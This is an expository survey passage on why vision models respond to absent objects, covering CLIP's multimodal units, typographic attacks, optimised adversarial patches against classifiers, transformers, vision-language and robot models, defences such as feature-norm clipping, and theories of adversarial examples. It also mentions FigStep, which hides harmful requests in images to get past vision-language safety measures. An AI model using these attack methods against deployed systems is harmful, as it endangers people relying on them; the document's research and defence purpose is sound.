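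One unit responds to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in drawings, and to the text "spider". Another, called a "positivity" unit, responds to pictures of the words "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". These words look different, so the unit can't simply be detecting a letter pattern. A finance unit, number 1330, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$".

The finance unit has one trigger if "finance" fairly describes what it responds to, and two if someone chose that label afterwards to cover both. Testing related stimuli can help distinguish these cases. A unit for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to his vice-president Mike Pence, as one would expect of a unit for a topic. The finance unit also responds to the words "price" and "cheap", which supports the single description.

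Goh and colleagues sampled 50 units from this layer and classified 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic and 6% as not yet interpretable. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share runs from 64% to 88%.

Some of CLIP's polysemantic units don't fit neatly into one category. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The words begin with the same letters, but the unit also responds to other things associated with each. Goh and colleagues suggest that such "conjoined" units might be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart, but they haven't ruled out coincidence.

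### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers often describe a unit from the few photographs that activate it most, which can completely hide a second trigger. Suppose cat faces activate a unit by up to 10 and car fronts by up to 8, and the collection has 500 cat pictures above 8. The 500 strongest examples then all show cats, even if many car fronts activate the unit more than an ordinary cat, which gives only 5.

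Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures that activated a CLIP unit for East Africa to different degrees. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium-strength activations, which are much more common, were mostly responses to people's ethnicity. Someone who saw only the top pictures would think the unit was for flags and names, and would miss what it responds to most of the time.

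One way to study a unit is to divide the range of its activations into equal intervals, sample the same number of pictures from each, and have a person label the pictures without seeing the activations. This shows what the unit responds to at each level of activation. It can still miss a rare trigger that activates the unit only some of the time, because the pictures where the trigger fails to activate the unit have activations near zero, as do a vast number of unrelated pictures.

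No sampling method can find a trigger that isn't in the collection. A set of ordinary photographs may contain few pictures of the string "$$$" and will contain no sticker optimised for the unit. Synthetic images don't depend on the collection, but for a unit with several triggers they often show only one, or mix them into an image that is hard to interpret.

### Typographic attacks

Many CLIP units respond to both objects and words, so Goh and colleagues tried to change the model's classifications by writing on pictures, which is called a typographic attack. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of the study, adding "$$$" to a picture of a dog activates the finance unit and makes the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

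The test used 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures and a linear probe, a single layer of weights trained to predict ImageNet classes from CLIP's activations. Without any attack, the probe classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly. The attack wrote the same text in a consistent font at eight fixed, arbitrarily chosen positions. It succeeded if it changed the top prediction to the target class.

| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
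|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached 97%. These rates are for text chosen because it works. Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for units sensitive to particular words, and found "shark" by searching through short class names. A random class name would probably do worse. Clutter alone can't explain the results, though. Covering part of a picture might cause errors, but it would rarely make the same one of 1,000 classes rank first.

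In one example, the model gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% for a photograph of a dog. When the word "pizza" was written on the photograph eight times, the model gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" also entered the top five, so the word seems to have activated features for food in general.

Handwriting on a piece of paper can also work, so an attacker needs neither a computer nor access to the model. The attack works only if the model has learned to respond to written words.

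### Whether a written word is a non-target trigger

A dog with "pizza" written over it meets the absence condition, as does a mug with the letters C-A-R on it. The word is related to the class, as a feeder is to a hummingbird, but the definition allows related triggers. Success rates alone can't show that the strength condition is met. The responses of individual units are more direct evidence, though a full test would compare the finance unit's activation for "$$$" with its activation for ordinary photographs of piggy banks.

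Responding to written words is useful for CLIP's training task because CLIP learned from captions, and the caption of a photograph of a pizzeria may well repeat the word on its sign. The response is arguably an error only when someone uses CLIP to identify the objects in a picture. The written word "pizza" is therefore a non-target trigger for ImageNet's pizza class, which requires a pizza, but would be an ordinary target for a class defined as "pictures about pizza".

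Two newer projects make the choice between reading the text in an image and recognising the object part of the task. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) introduces RIO-Bench, which pairs questions about the same scene so that a model must use the text for one and ignore it for the other. It reports that recent vision-language models and existing defences fail to do both well. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that can be instructed to represent either the text or the object. The paper's baseline models, which take no such instruction, scored 48.31% on ImageNet pictures with another class's name written in the middle.

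A word in an image may also affect CLIP through its spelling rather than its meaning. Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's activations for pictures of different words. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation", which are related in meaning, but also "Box" and "Lightbox", which only look similar, so both meaning and spelling seem to contribute. In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) built a dataset to separate the two, using word pairs that share a meaning but look different and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning.

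Text in an image can also act as an instruction to a vision-language model. *QuISE* (2026) cites FigStep, an attack that puts harmful requests into pictures to bypass safety measures designed for typed text. This is a different problem because it doesn't depend on a feature for an absent object.

### Vision-language models of 2025 and 2026

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with real handwriting. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The researchers made a second version of each photograph by painting over the writing in the note's colour, and a third by putting the word back digitally.

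Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 CLIP-like models, average accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 with digital text. The table also includes some models that give written answers to questions about pictures. Both LLaVA models use the CLIP model in the first row as their image encoder.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
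|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel version | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Random guessing between two options would score 50%. The CLIP model scored 33.9%, so it chose the written word about twice as often as the object. These figures aren't comparable with the success rates from 2021, when the model chose among 1,000 classes. Offering the written word as an answer may also make the attack easier than asking an open question.

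The two LLaVA models use the same encoder, but the one with the larger language model does much better. The encoder's output must therefore still contain information about the object, as it did for the apple labelled "iPod". The first row is not exactly comparable with the next two, because CLIP compares a single summary of the picture with the captions, while LLaVA receives separate outputs for the picture's patches. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that weak encoders cause much of the vulnerability, but giving LLaVA a more robust encoder brought no clear gain in a preliminary experiment.

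One CLIP architecture, ViT-B/16, scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten words, depending on which set of captioned pictures it was trained on. Larger sticky notes lowered accuracy, and dividing the picture into smaller patches generally did too. The number of parameters made no noticeable difference among the CLIP-type models.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested five CLIP models on four sets of pictures with misleading text. Without a defence, the models named the written word in 31% to 53% of the pictures, depending on the model and the set. They also tested newer question-answering models on RIO-Bench questions where the text is a distraction. Averaged over three difficulty levels, Qwen3-VL 8B answered 70.1% correctly, InternVL3.5 8B 58.2% and Gemma 3 12B 48.2%.

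These averages also reflect how hard the questions are without any added text, so they don't measure the damage from the text alone. Larger models don't always do better under attack. Qwen3-VL 30B averaged 65.0% and InternVL3.5 14B averaged 53.1%, each below the 8B version of the same model. The gaps are well above the run-to-run variation of at most 0.8 points that *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports for three models of 8B to 12B on the same benchmark. The question-answering models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so it is still unknown how the flagship models of 2026 respond to a misleading sticky note.

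## Adversarial patches and how they take over the decision

A sticky note with the word "taxi" on it fools CLIP because the model learned to respond to that word. An attacker who can run an optimisation algorithm doesn't need a word, because the algorithm can set every pixel of a sticker to raise the target class's score. The resulting adversarial patch need not look like anything a person could name.

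### The objective

The method of Brown and colleagues searches for the patch $\hat{p}$ that solves

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; t \sim T,\; l \sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph from a training set $X$, $l$ is a location in the photograph, and $t$ is a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. The operator $A(p, x, l, t)$ applies $t$ to the patch $p$ and then overwrites the pixels of $x$ at $l$ with the result. $\Pr(\hat{y} \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class $\hat{y}$ for the altered photograph, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random photographs, transformations and locations. The search changes only the patch's pixels, while the network's weights stay fixed.

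Averaging over photographs makes the patch universal. With a single photograph, the search could exploit its particular details, such as an edge of the banana that already resembles part of a toaster. Averaging over locations and transformations keeps the patch working when someone places it carelessly or photographs it from further away.

The logarithm favours patches that work on every picture over patches that work almost perfectly on some and fail on others. Suppose one patch gives "toaster" a probability of 99% on half the pictures and 0.1% on the other half, and another gives it 50% on all of them. The average probabilities are almost the same, but the average logarithms are about −3.46 and −0.69, so the second patch scores much higher.

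A small-perturbation attack must keep the change at each pixel small, but the objective for a patch doesn't require this. The attacker is constrained by the patch's area instead.

### Tests on five networks

Brown and colleagues attacked five ImageNet networks with adversarial patches: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Some of the attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker has access to the network and can calculate how each pixel affects its output. For these, they either optimised a patch against a single network and tested it on that network, or optimised one patch against all five and averaged its success across them. For the held-out test, they optimised a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the fifth.

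"Adversarial Patch" reports tests of each patch size on 400 randomly chosen test pictures, with the patch pasted at random locations. The control, a picture of a real toaster, did much worse. The paper plots the success rates but doesn't give figures. It also notes that a patch that must produce a chosen class in any picture on an unseen network needs to be much larger than one made to cause any error in a single known picture.

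They then printed the patch from the five-network attack on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table next to a banana. VGG-16 classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and as "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. This was a white-box demonstration, because VGG-16 was one of the five networks used to make the patch. The printed patch also had some effect on Demitasse, a phone app it was not designed to fool, but only when it took up a large part of the picture.

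### Salience and the toaster control

Brown and colleagues hypothesize that the patch determines the prediction because it is much more salient to the network than any real object. The control, a toaster picture of the same size, gives this some support. The picture and the patch hide the same amount of the scene, so covering things up can't explain why the patch moves the prediction further. Because its effect is larger, the patch probably activates toaster features at least as strongly as a small toaster does, as the strength condition requires.

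The comparison is uneven, though, because the patch was the best of many the optimiser tested, while the control was a single unoptimised picture of a toaster. Another photograph of a toaster might have done better. The control also can't show whether the patch activates the same features as a toaster or different ones that raise the same logit.

More fundamentally, the hypothesis needs a definition of "salient" that doesn't depend on the label. If the most salient item is defined as the one that determines the label, the hypothesis only restates the result. It becomes testable if salience is defined as something measurable inside the network, such as the size of the features at the patch's position.

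### Four positions against twenty

ResNet-50 turns a 224-by-224 picture into a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors, one for each of 49 positions. It then averages the 49 vectors, a step called global average pooling, and computes the logits from the average. If $f_{ij}$ is the vector at position $(i,j)$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and constant for class $c$, then

$$z_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} w_c^{\top} f_{ij} + b_c$$

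Each position therefore makes its own contribution, $w_c^{\top} f_{ij}$, and the logit depends only on the total.

Suppose a banana fills 20 positions and each adds 12 to the banana class's total, making it 240. A patch that fills 4 other positions must add 60 at each to its own class's total to tie. To get 99% against the banana, the patch's class needs a logit 4.6 higher. Because the logit is an average over 49 positions, its total must be about 225 higher, which requires about 116 at each of the 4 positions. Averaging does not limit how much a single position can contribute.

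Capping each position's contribution would stop these patches. With a cap of 15, the patch can add at most 60. The banana still adds 240, because none of its positions was above 15, and it wins by odds of about 39 to 1. The cap would not help a small banana that filled only 3 positions and added 36, which is less than the 60 the patch can add.

A position's contribution also equals $\|w_c\|\,\|f_{ij}\|\cos\theta$, where $\|f_{ij}\|$ is the length, or norm, of the feature vector and $\theta$ is the angle between it and the class weights. The cosine can't exceed 1, so once the patch's features point in the same direction as the "toaster" weights, only a larger norm can increase their contribution.

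### Feature norms and clipping

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, looked for these large norms in real networks. They compared the feature vectors of a picture with and without a patch, and defined the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_{i,j}\|f^{*}_{ij}\|}{\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\|\tilde{f}_{ij}\|}$$

where $\tilde{f}_{ij}$ is the vector at a position in the clean picture and $f^{*}_{ij}$ is the change that the patch causes there. They also derived a minimum for $R$. If the network classifies the clean picture confidently and the patch's features point in the best possible direction, the patch changes the label only if

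$$\sum_{i,j}\|f^{*}_{ij}\| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sum_{i,j}\|\tilde{f}_{ij}\|$$

So the changes must add up to at least 71% of the total length of the clean vectors. (The $\sqrt{2}$ comes from a direction that adds to the target class and subtracts from the true class equally. The best patch in this derivation doesn't leave the banana's logit alone.)

If the patch could spread its effect evenly over all 49 positions, each vector would need to change by only 0.71 times the average length. But a pixel's influence on a position falls off with distance, roughly like a bell curve, so a small patch can't affect distant positions much and has to concentrate its effect in one place. Using the measured width of this curve in ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues calculated that $R$ should be at least 2.2.

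They checked this on ImageNet with patches covering 5% of the picture at random locations. They made the patches with LaVAN, which maximises the gap between the target's logit and that of the originally predicted class. The minimum held for 99.2% of the pictures, even though the derivation assumes ideal directions and ignores the constants $b_c$. The average ratio at the centre of the patch also grew through the network, from 1.05 in an early block to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39 in the last.

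This shows that large norms accompany successful patches. To find out whether the patches need them, Yu and colleagues added a feature norm clipping layer after each block of the network:

$$g_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\|f_{ij}\|}\,\min\big(\|f_{ij}\|,\; \alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big)$$

Here $\overline{\|f\|}$ is the average norm over the grid. The layer keeps each vector's direction but shortens any vector longer than $\alpha$ times the average. At $\alpha = 1.1$, hardly any position can stand out, and the network chooses a class mainly because many positions support it. The layer has no trainable parameters, but the network needs one more pass through the training images to readjust its internal averages.

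They then made new patches against the clipped networks, so the attacker knew about the clipping. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly, with "toaster" as the target class.

| Network | Clean pictures | Patch by Brown and colleagues' method | LaVAN patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50, clipped | 73.3% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
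| Inception-v3, clipped | 74.3% | 59.6% | 59.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.6% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| MobileNet-v2, clipped | 65.5% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

A clipped ResNet-50 with $\alpha = 1.0$ had similar accuracy under attack for other target classes, from 55.7% for "paper towel" to 63.3% for "water jug". Long thin patches were slightly more effective against it than square ones, as expected from the argument, because their effect spreads over more of the grid. Accuracy was 55.4% with a patch four times as wide as it was high, compared with 58.3% for a square one. Patches made for a single picture reduced accuracy to 50.6%. The derivation assumes a universal patch, and Yu and colleagues leave open why clipping still works as well as it does against single-picture patches.

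The most useful comparison is with local gradient smoothing, a defence that smooths out abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With this defence, ResNet-50's accuracy was only 1.0% against an attacker who knew about it. So a patch can work without the noisy look of the early examples, but it seems much harder to make one that works without large norms.

Clipping is good causal evidence because removing the proposed cause removes most of the effect, but the test is imperfect. Clipping also shortens the features of real objects and lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy by about 3 points. According to Yu and colleagues' derivation, it shrinks the gradients at the clipped positions, which the optimiser uses to find a patch. Some patches may therefore have failed because the search was harder, and a better search might find stronger ones. Even with clipping, a patch still sometimes determined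 the prediction, for example on a picture of chocolate sauce, whose faint texture probably gave it small features to begin with.

*PatchGuard* (2020) describes the same constraint in networks whose units each take input from only a small part of the image. A patch in such a network can affect only a few local features, so the attacker has to create a small region of abnormally high values. PatchGuard's defence detects and masks that region.

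### Redirecting attention in vision transformers

Global average pooling gives each position a fixed weight of 1/49, but a vision transformer computes its weights from the image, so a patch can also increase its own weight.

A transformer represents each tile of the picture, usually 16 by 16 pixels, as a vector called a token. An additional class token collects evidence for the label. In every layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

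$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is their dimension. Token $i$ then takes in the average of all the values, using these weights.

A 224-by-224 picture gives 196 tiles plus the class token. If all the scores in the exponents are equal, each token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If a patch raises the score of its own tile by 10, that tile's weight becomes 99%. The class token then takes in almost nothing but the patch's value, even if that value has an ordinary length. (Real transformers soften this, since they have many layers, run several attention computations in each, and carry the old token forward alongside the new information.)

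*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why one key can attract so many queries at once. In trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys form another far from it. An attacker who moves a single key towards the query cluster can make it the best match for most of the queries. Large weights make this easier because they amplify small changes in the input.

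Standard attacks make little use of this weakness because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so the optimiser treats the weights as nearly constant. Lovisotto and colleagues added a term to the objective that directly rewards a high match between the queries and the patch's key, measured before the softmax. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a 16-by-16 patch in the top-left corner. DeiT is a vision transformer with a different training recipe.

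| Network | No patch | Standard attack | With attention term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384-pixel pictures | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384-pixel pictures | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

The patch covers 0.5% of a picture 224 pixels wide and less than 0.2% of one 384 pixels wide. But this attack was easier than the one with the toaster sticker, because the attacker made a new patch for every picture, fixed its position in advance, and counted any wrong label as a success. A wrong label alone doesn't establish non-target triggering, so most of these results are not direct evidence of it.

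The networks in the table also differ in how they were trained. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, removed that difference by training a ResNet-50 and a similarly sized DeiT with the same settings. One optimised tile changed the label of 30.6% of pictures for the ResNet and 61.5% for the DeiT. When the attacker had to reach a randomly chosen target class, the figures were 7.4% and 24.9%. Natural damage such as blur or noise, applied to 96 of the 196 tiles, changed more of the ResNet's labels (18.2%) than the DeiT's (7.4%).

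Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention, which can shift away from a damaged tile or towards an optimised one. Their maps of which pixels mattered show that part of the DeiT's attention shifted to the patch but most stayed on the object, so the takeover is less complete than in the 99% example.

They tested the explanation by dividing the scores by a temperature $T > 1$ before the softmax, which evens out the weights. In the example above, $T = 2$ would lower the patch's weight from 99% to 43%. This made the transformers more robust and barely changed their clean accuracy. Results from two other architectures also support the explanation. MLP-Mixer cuts pictures into tiles but has no attention, and a single tile fooled it only about as often as it fooled the ResNet. Swin, a transformer that limits attention to local windows of tiles, was about as robust as the convolutional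 networks.

Based on the salience hypothesis, Brown and colleagues expected that in an object detector, which labels each object separately, a toaster patch would produce a "toaster" label and leave the other labels unchanged. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked DETR, a detector that has a convolutional first stage followed by a transformer. They put a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture in one corner and optimised it to make objects go undetected. They ignored any detection that mostly overlapped the patch. The standard detection score fell from 54.4 to about 2 in one version of DETR and from 53.0 to 21.0 in another. A patch can therefore affect distant parts of a picture when attention connects them, although this doesn't show that a patch optimised only for "toaster" would do so.

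Large norms are a less reliable sign of an attack in transformers than in convolutional networks. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how transformers produce high-norm tokens in uninformative parts of ordinary pictures, and how these tokens receive excessive attention from other tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that such tokens behave roughly like a constant that steadies the attention weights. An attacker may therefore be exploiting a function that some background tiles already serve, though neither paper tests this on adversarial patches.

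### Natural-looking patches

Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches by requiring each patch to stay close to a starting picture, such as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign. These patches kept much of their ability to fool the classifier.

Doan and colleagues searched for adversarial patches only among pictures that an image generator trained on flowers can produce. In a survey, 250 people found these flower patches much more natural than earlier patches. In a second survey, people often found them about as natural as real flowers.

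The patches covered 10% to 20% of each picture. Doan and colleagues found them using 100 pictures and tested them on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. Four patches, made for three networks, produced their target classes ("custard apple", "artichoke", "pineapple" and "conch") in 94.1% to 95.1% of cases.

A patch that large hides a lot of the picture, so they also pasted ordinary flowers and plain colours, covering about 20% of the picture's area, onto 1,000 pictures. The network misclassified 21.1% of the pictures without a patch, 24.9% with random colours and 30.5% with random flowers. These figures count every error, not only those that land on one chosen class. Neither hiding part of the picture nor a general response to flowers can explain a 95% success rate for "conch".

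This is a better control than the single toaster picture, because it uses 256 different flowers from the same source as the patches. The flowers that work evidently differ from most flowers in some way that people don't notice.

### Where the patch sits

Doan and colleagues moved their "conch" patch to nine positions, including all four corners and the centre. On the full validation set, its success rate stayed between 91.8% and 96.5%. If the patch had worked by covering the object, it should have succeeded much more often in the centre.

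Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, seem to find the opposite. They placed ten published universal patches across the ImageNet validation images in two-pixel steps, running ResNet-50 more than 100 million times. A 50-by-50 patch designed to produce the label "plate", which covers 5% of the image, changed 39% of the previously correct labels when placed at random. But 84% of the images had at least one location where the patch changed the label. With a 10-by-10 version, which covers 0.2% of the image (the paper gives 2%), 69% of the images still had such a location.

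Doan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose one particular wrong class, while Kimhi and colleagues counted any change of label. Even a plain grey square, tried at thousands of positions, would probably change the label of some pictures the classifier was unsure about, so the 69% doesn't measure the effect of the pattern.

Kimhi and colleagues also used a second network to outline the object, then placed the patch where it covered as much of the object as possible. This raised the success rate of the 50-by-50 "plate" patch from 39% to 46% on ResNet-50, and from 36% to 39% on an adversarially trained version. Covering the object lowers its total score, which may be one reason, as the averaging example suggests. If the patch covers 4 of the banana's 20 positions, the banana total falls from 240 to 192, so the patch can tie with a score of 48 at each of those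 4 positions instead of 60. This helps a small or weak patch, but makes little difference if the patch's total is already much higher than the object's.

How much a patch's position matters depends on the architecture. Gu and colleagues found that patches on ResNets worked best near the centre, even when they used only pictures with the object in a corner. This is probably because central pixels affect more of the network's units. On DeiT, patches worked about equally well in every position.

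Patches made for one fixed position are much more fragile than universal ones. When Gu and colleagues moved such patches sideways by a single pixel, the patches fooled the smallest DeiT in only about 2.5% of cases. Moving them by 16 pixels, so that they again filled exactly one tile, brought the rate back up to about 29%. The same patches hardly worked on other pictures. The original objective avoids this fragility by averaging over locations and photographs, but requires a larger patch.

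### Vision-language models

An attacker can treat the first word of a model's written answer as a class, even though the model has no list of classes. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* does this with PaliGemma 2, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The picture shows a red traffic light and the question is "should I stop or go?" The attack raises the logit for "go" relative to the logit for "stop". The same method can produce "eject", an answer that a driving system's designer might not have planned for.

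In NVIDIA's version that changes pixels across the whole picture, the logit for "go" rose from 11.8 to 13.7 between the 4th and 20th steps, while the logit for "stop" fell from 13.1 to 5.6. Most of the change therefore came from suppressing the right answer, so the strength condition may not hold. A second version changed only a white square in the picture, like a sticker. It worked only when placed exactly to the pixel, because the attack had not averaged over positions or lighting. NVIDIA recommends adding the same kind of random variation that Brown and colleagues used.

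That attack needs the model's weights. The attack in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the model's text output. It divides the picture into tiles, blacks out one at a time, and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. It then replaces the most sensitive tile with noise, tries small random changes, and keeps moving in the directions that bring the answer closer to the attacker's goal. If one tile isn't enough, it adds the next. It measures meaning with CLIP's text encoder, so it needs no scores or gradients from the model under attack. It makes new patches for each picture and places them on tiles that the answer depends on, so a successful untargeted attack combines the effect of hiding useful evidence with the effect of the optimised pattern.

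In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) made a universal patch for models that interpret infrared images. The patch is a grid of curved lines that can be attached to clothing, and a single patch degraded labels, captions and answers to questions. Its objective has no target class and instead pushes the image's representation away from the region where clean images of people lie. The attack therefore succeeds when the model fails to recognize the person, and the objective doesn't specify what the model should report instead.

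Published patch tests on the flagship vision-language models of 2026 are hard to find. Some recent work attacks models that control robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) still averages over scenes and random placements, but replaces the target class's probability with a measure of how far the robot's actions go wrong. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) uses natural-looking patches to steer the robot towards an action the attacker chose.

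## Competing explanations of why optimised triggers exist

The salience hypothesis describes how a patch can affect a classifier's output more than a banana in the same image, but not why the classifier responds so strongly to a pattern absent from its training images. Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for this response, but they developed them for small-perturbation adversarial examples and meaningless images, so the explanations may not apply to visible patches.

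### Many small effects adding up

The linear explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Its premise is that a network behaves almost linearly around any given picture. If a unit computes $w^\top x$ for a picture $x$, then a change $\eta$ to the picture adds $w^\top \eta$. When no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the best choice for an attacker is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which adds

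$$w^\top \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ stays the same however large the picture is, while the sum grows with the number of pixels. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The unit's output rises by 5.9 if all the changes push it up, but typically moves by about 0.015 if their signs are random.

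If this explanation is right, one easily computed step should be enough to fool a network. The fast gradient sign method takes such a step, changing every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. It fooled a wide variety of models. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

However, a single step can also work on a function that is only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity premise on networks that consist of linear pieces joined together, as many do. A picture and its altered version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The paper concludes that the premise is false. That may go too far, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and then the sum above would still be about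 right. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) also object, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

### Predictive features that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) instead look for the explanation in the data. They assume that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice, and that classifiers learn these patterns just as they learn the hummingbird feeder.

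They define this for two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature is any function $f$ from pictures to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

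A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

If attacks work by changing these features, the altered picture should contain real information about the target class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set made only of altered pictures. For each picture, they chose a target class and changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled it with the target class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting set looks like clear photographs with wrong labels. They trained a network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

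The target class was random in one version and depended on the original class in the other, where every dog, for example, became a "cat". The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
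| Altered pictures, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. A network that had learned what people see in those pictures would call every real dog a cat and get almost nothing right. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, but the network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something about cats from pictures that show other things.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they mainly contained the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

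Two replies limit what the experiment shows. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the small change might also shift features that people do use slightly towards the target class. He measured this effect in the random version and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy. The objection is weaker for the fixed version, in which the visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful, so some adversarial examples don't depend on predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that predictive features are one cause of the vulnerability.

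They also count Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, the tendency of an attack made for one network to work on another. If two networks learn the same predictive features, an attack on those features should fool both. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target pictures, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures.

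*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that these features are useful for predicting labels and not just a result of overfitting to one training set. On that view, the classifier's mistake is relative to what people meant by the label.

### Extrapolation far from the training data

Training only constrains a network's output on pictures similar to the ones it has seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show what can happen elsewhere. A ReLU is a function that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so its logits there are

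$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

with a different $V$ and $a$ for each region. Now multiply an input by a growing number $\alpha$. After a certain point it stays in one region for good, and from then on the gap between two logits generally grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If the gap is $0.5\alpha$ and there are only two classes, the favoured class gets 73% at $\alpha = 2$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$. Nothing about the input has become more like that class.

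The extrapolation account predicts confident answers for inputs unlike any training picture, even without a careful search. It fits the fooling images well, but the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that pixel values have a maximum, so no picture can be arbitrarily far from the training data.

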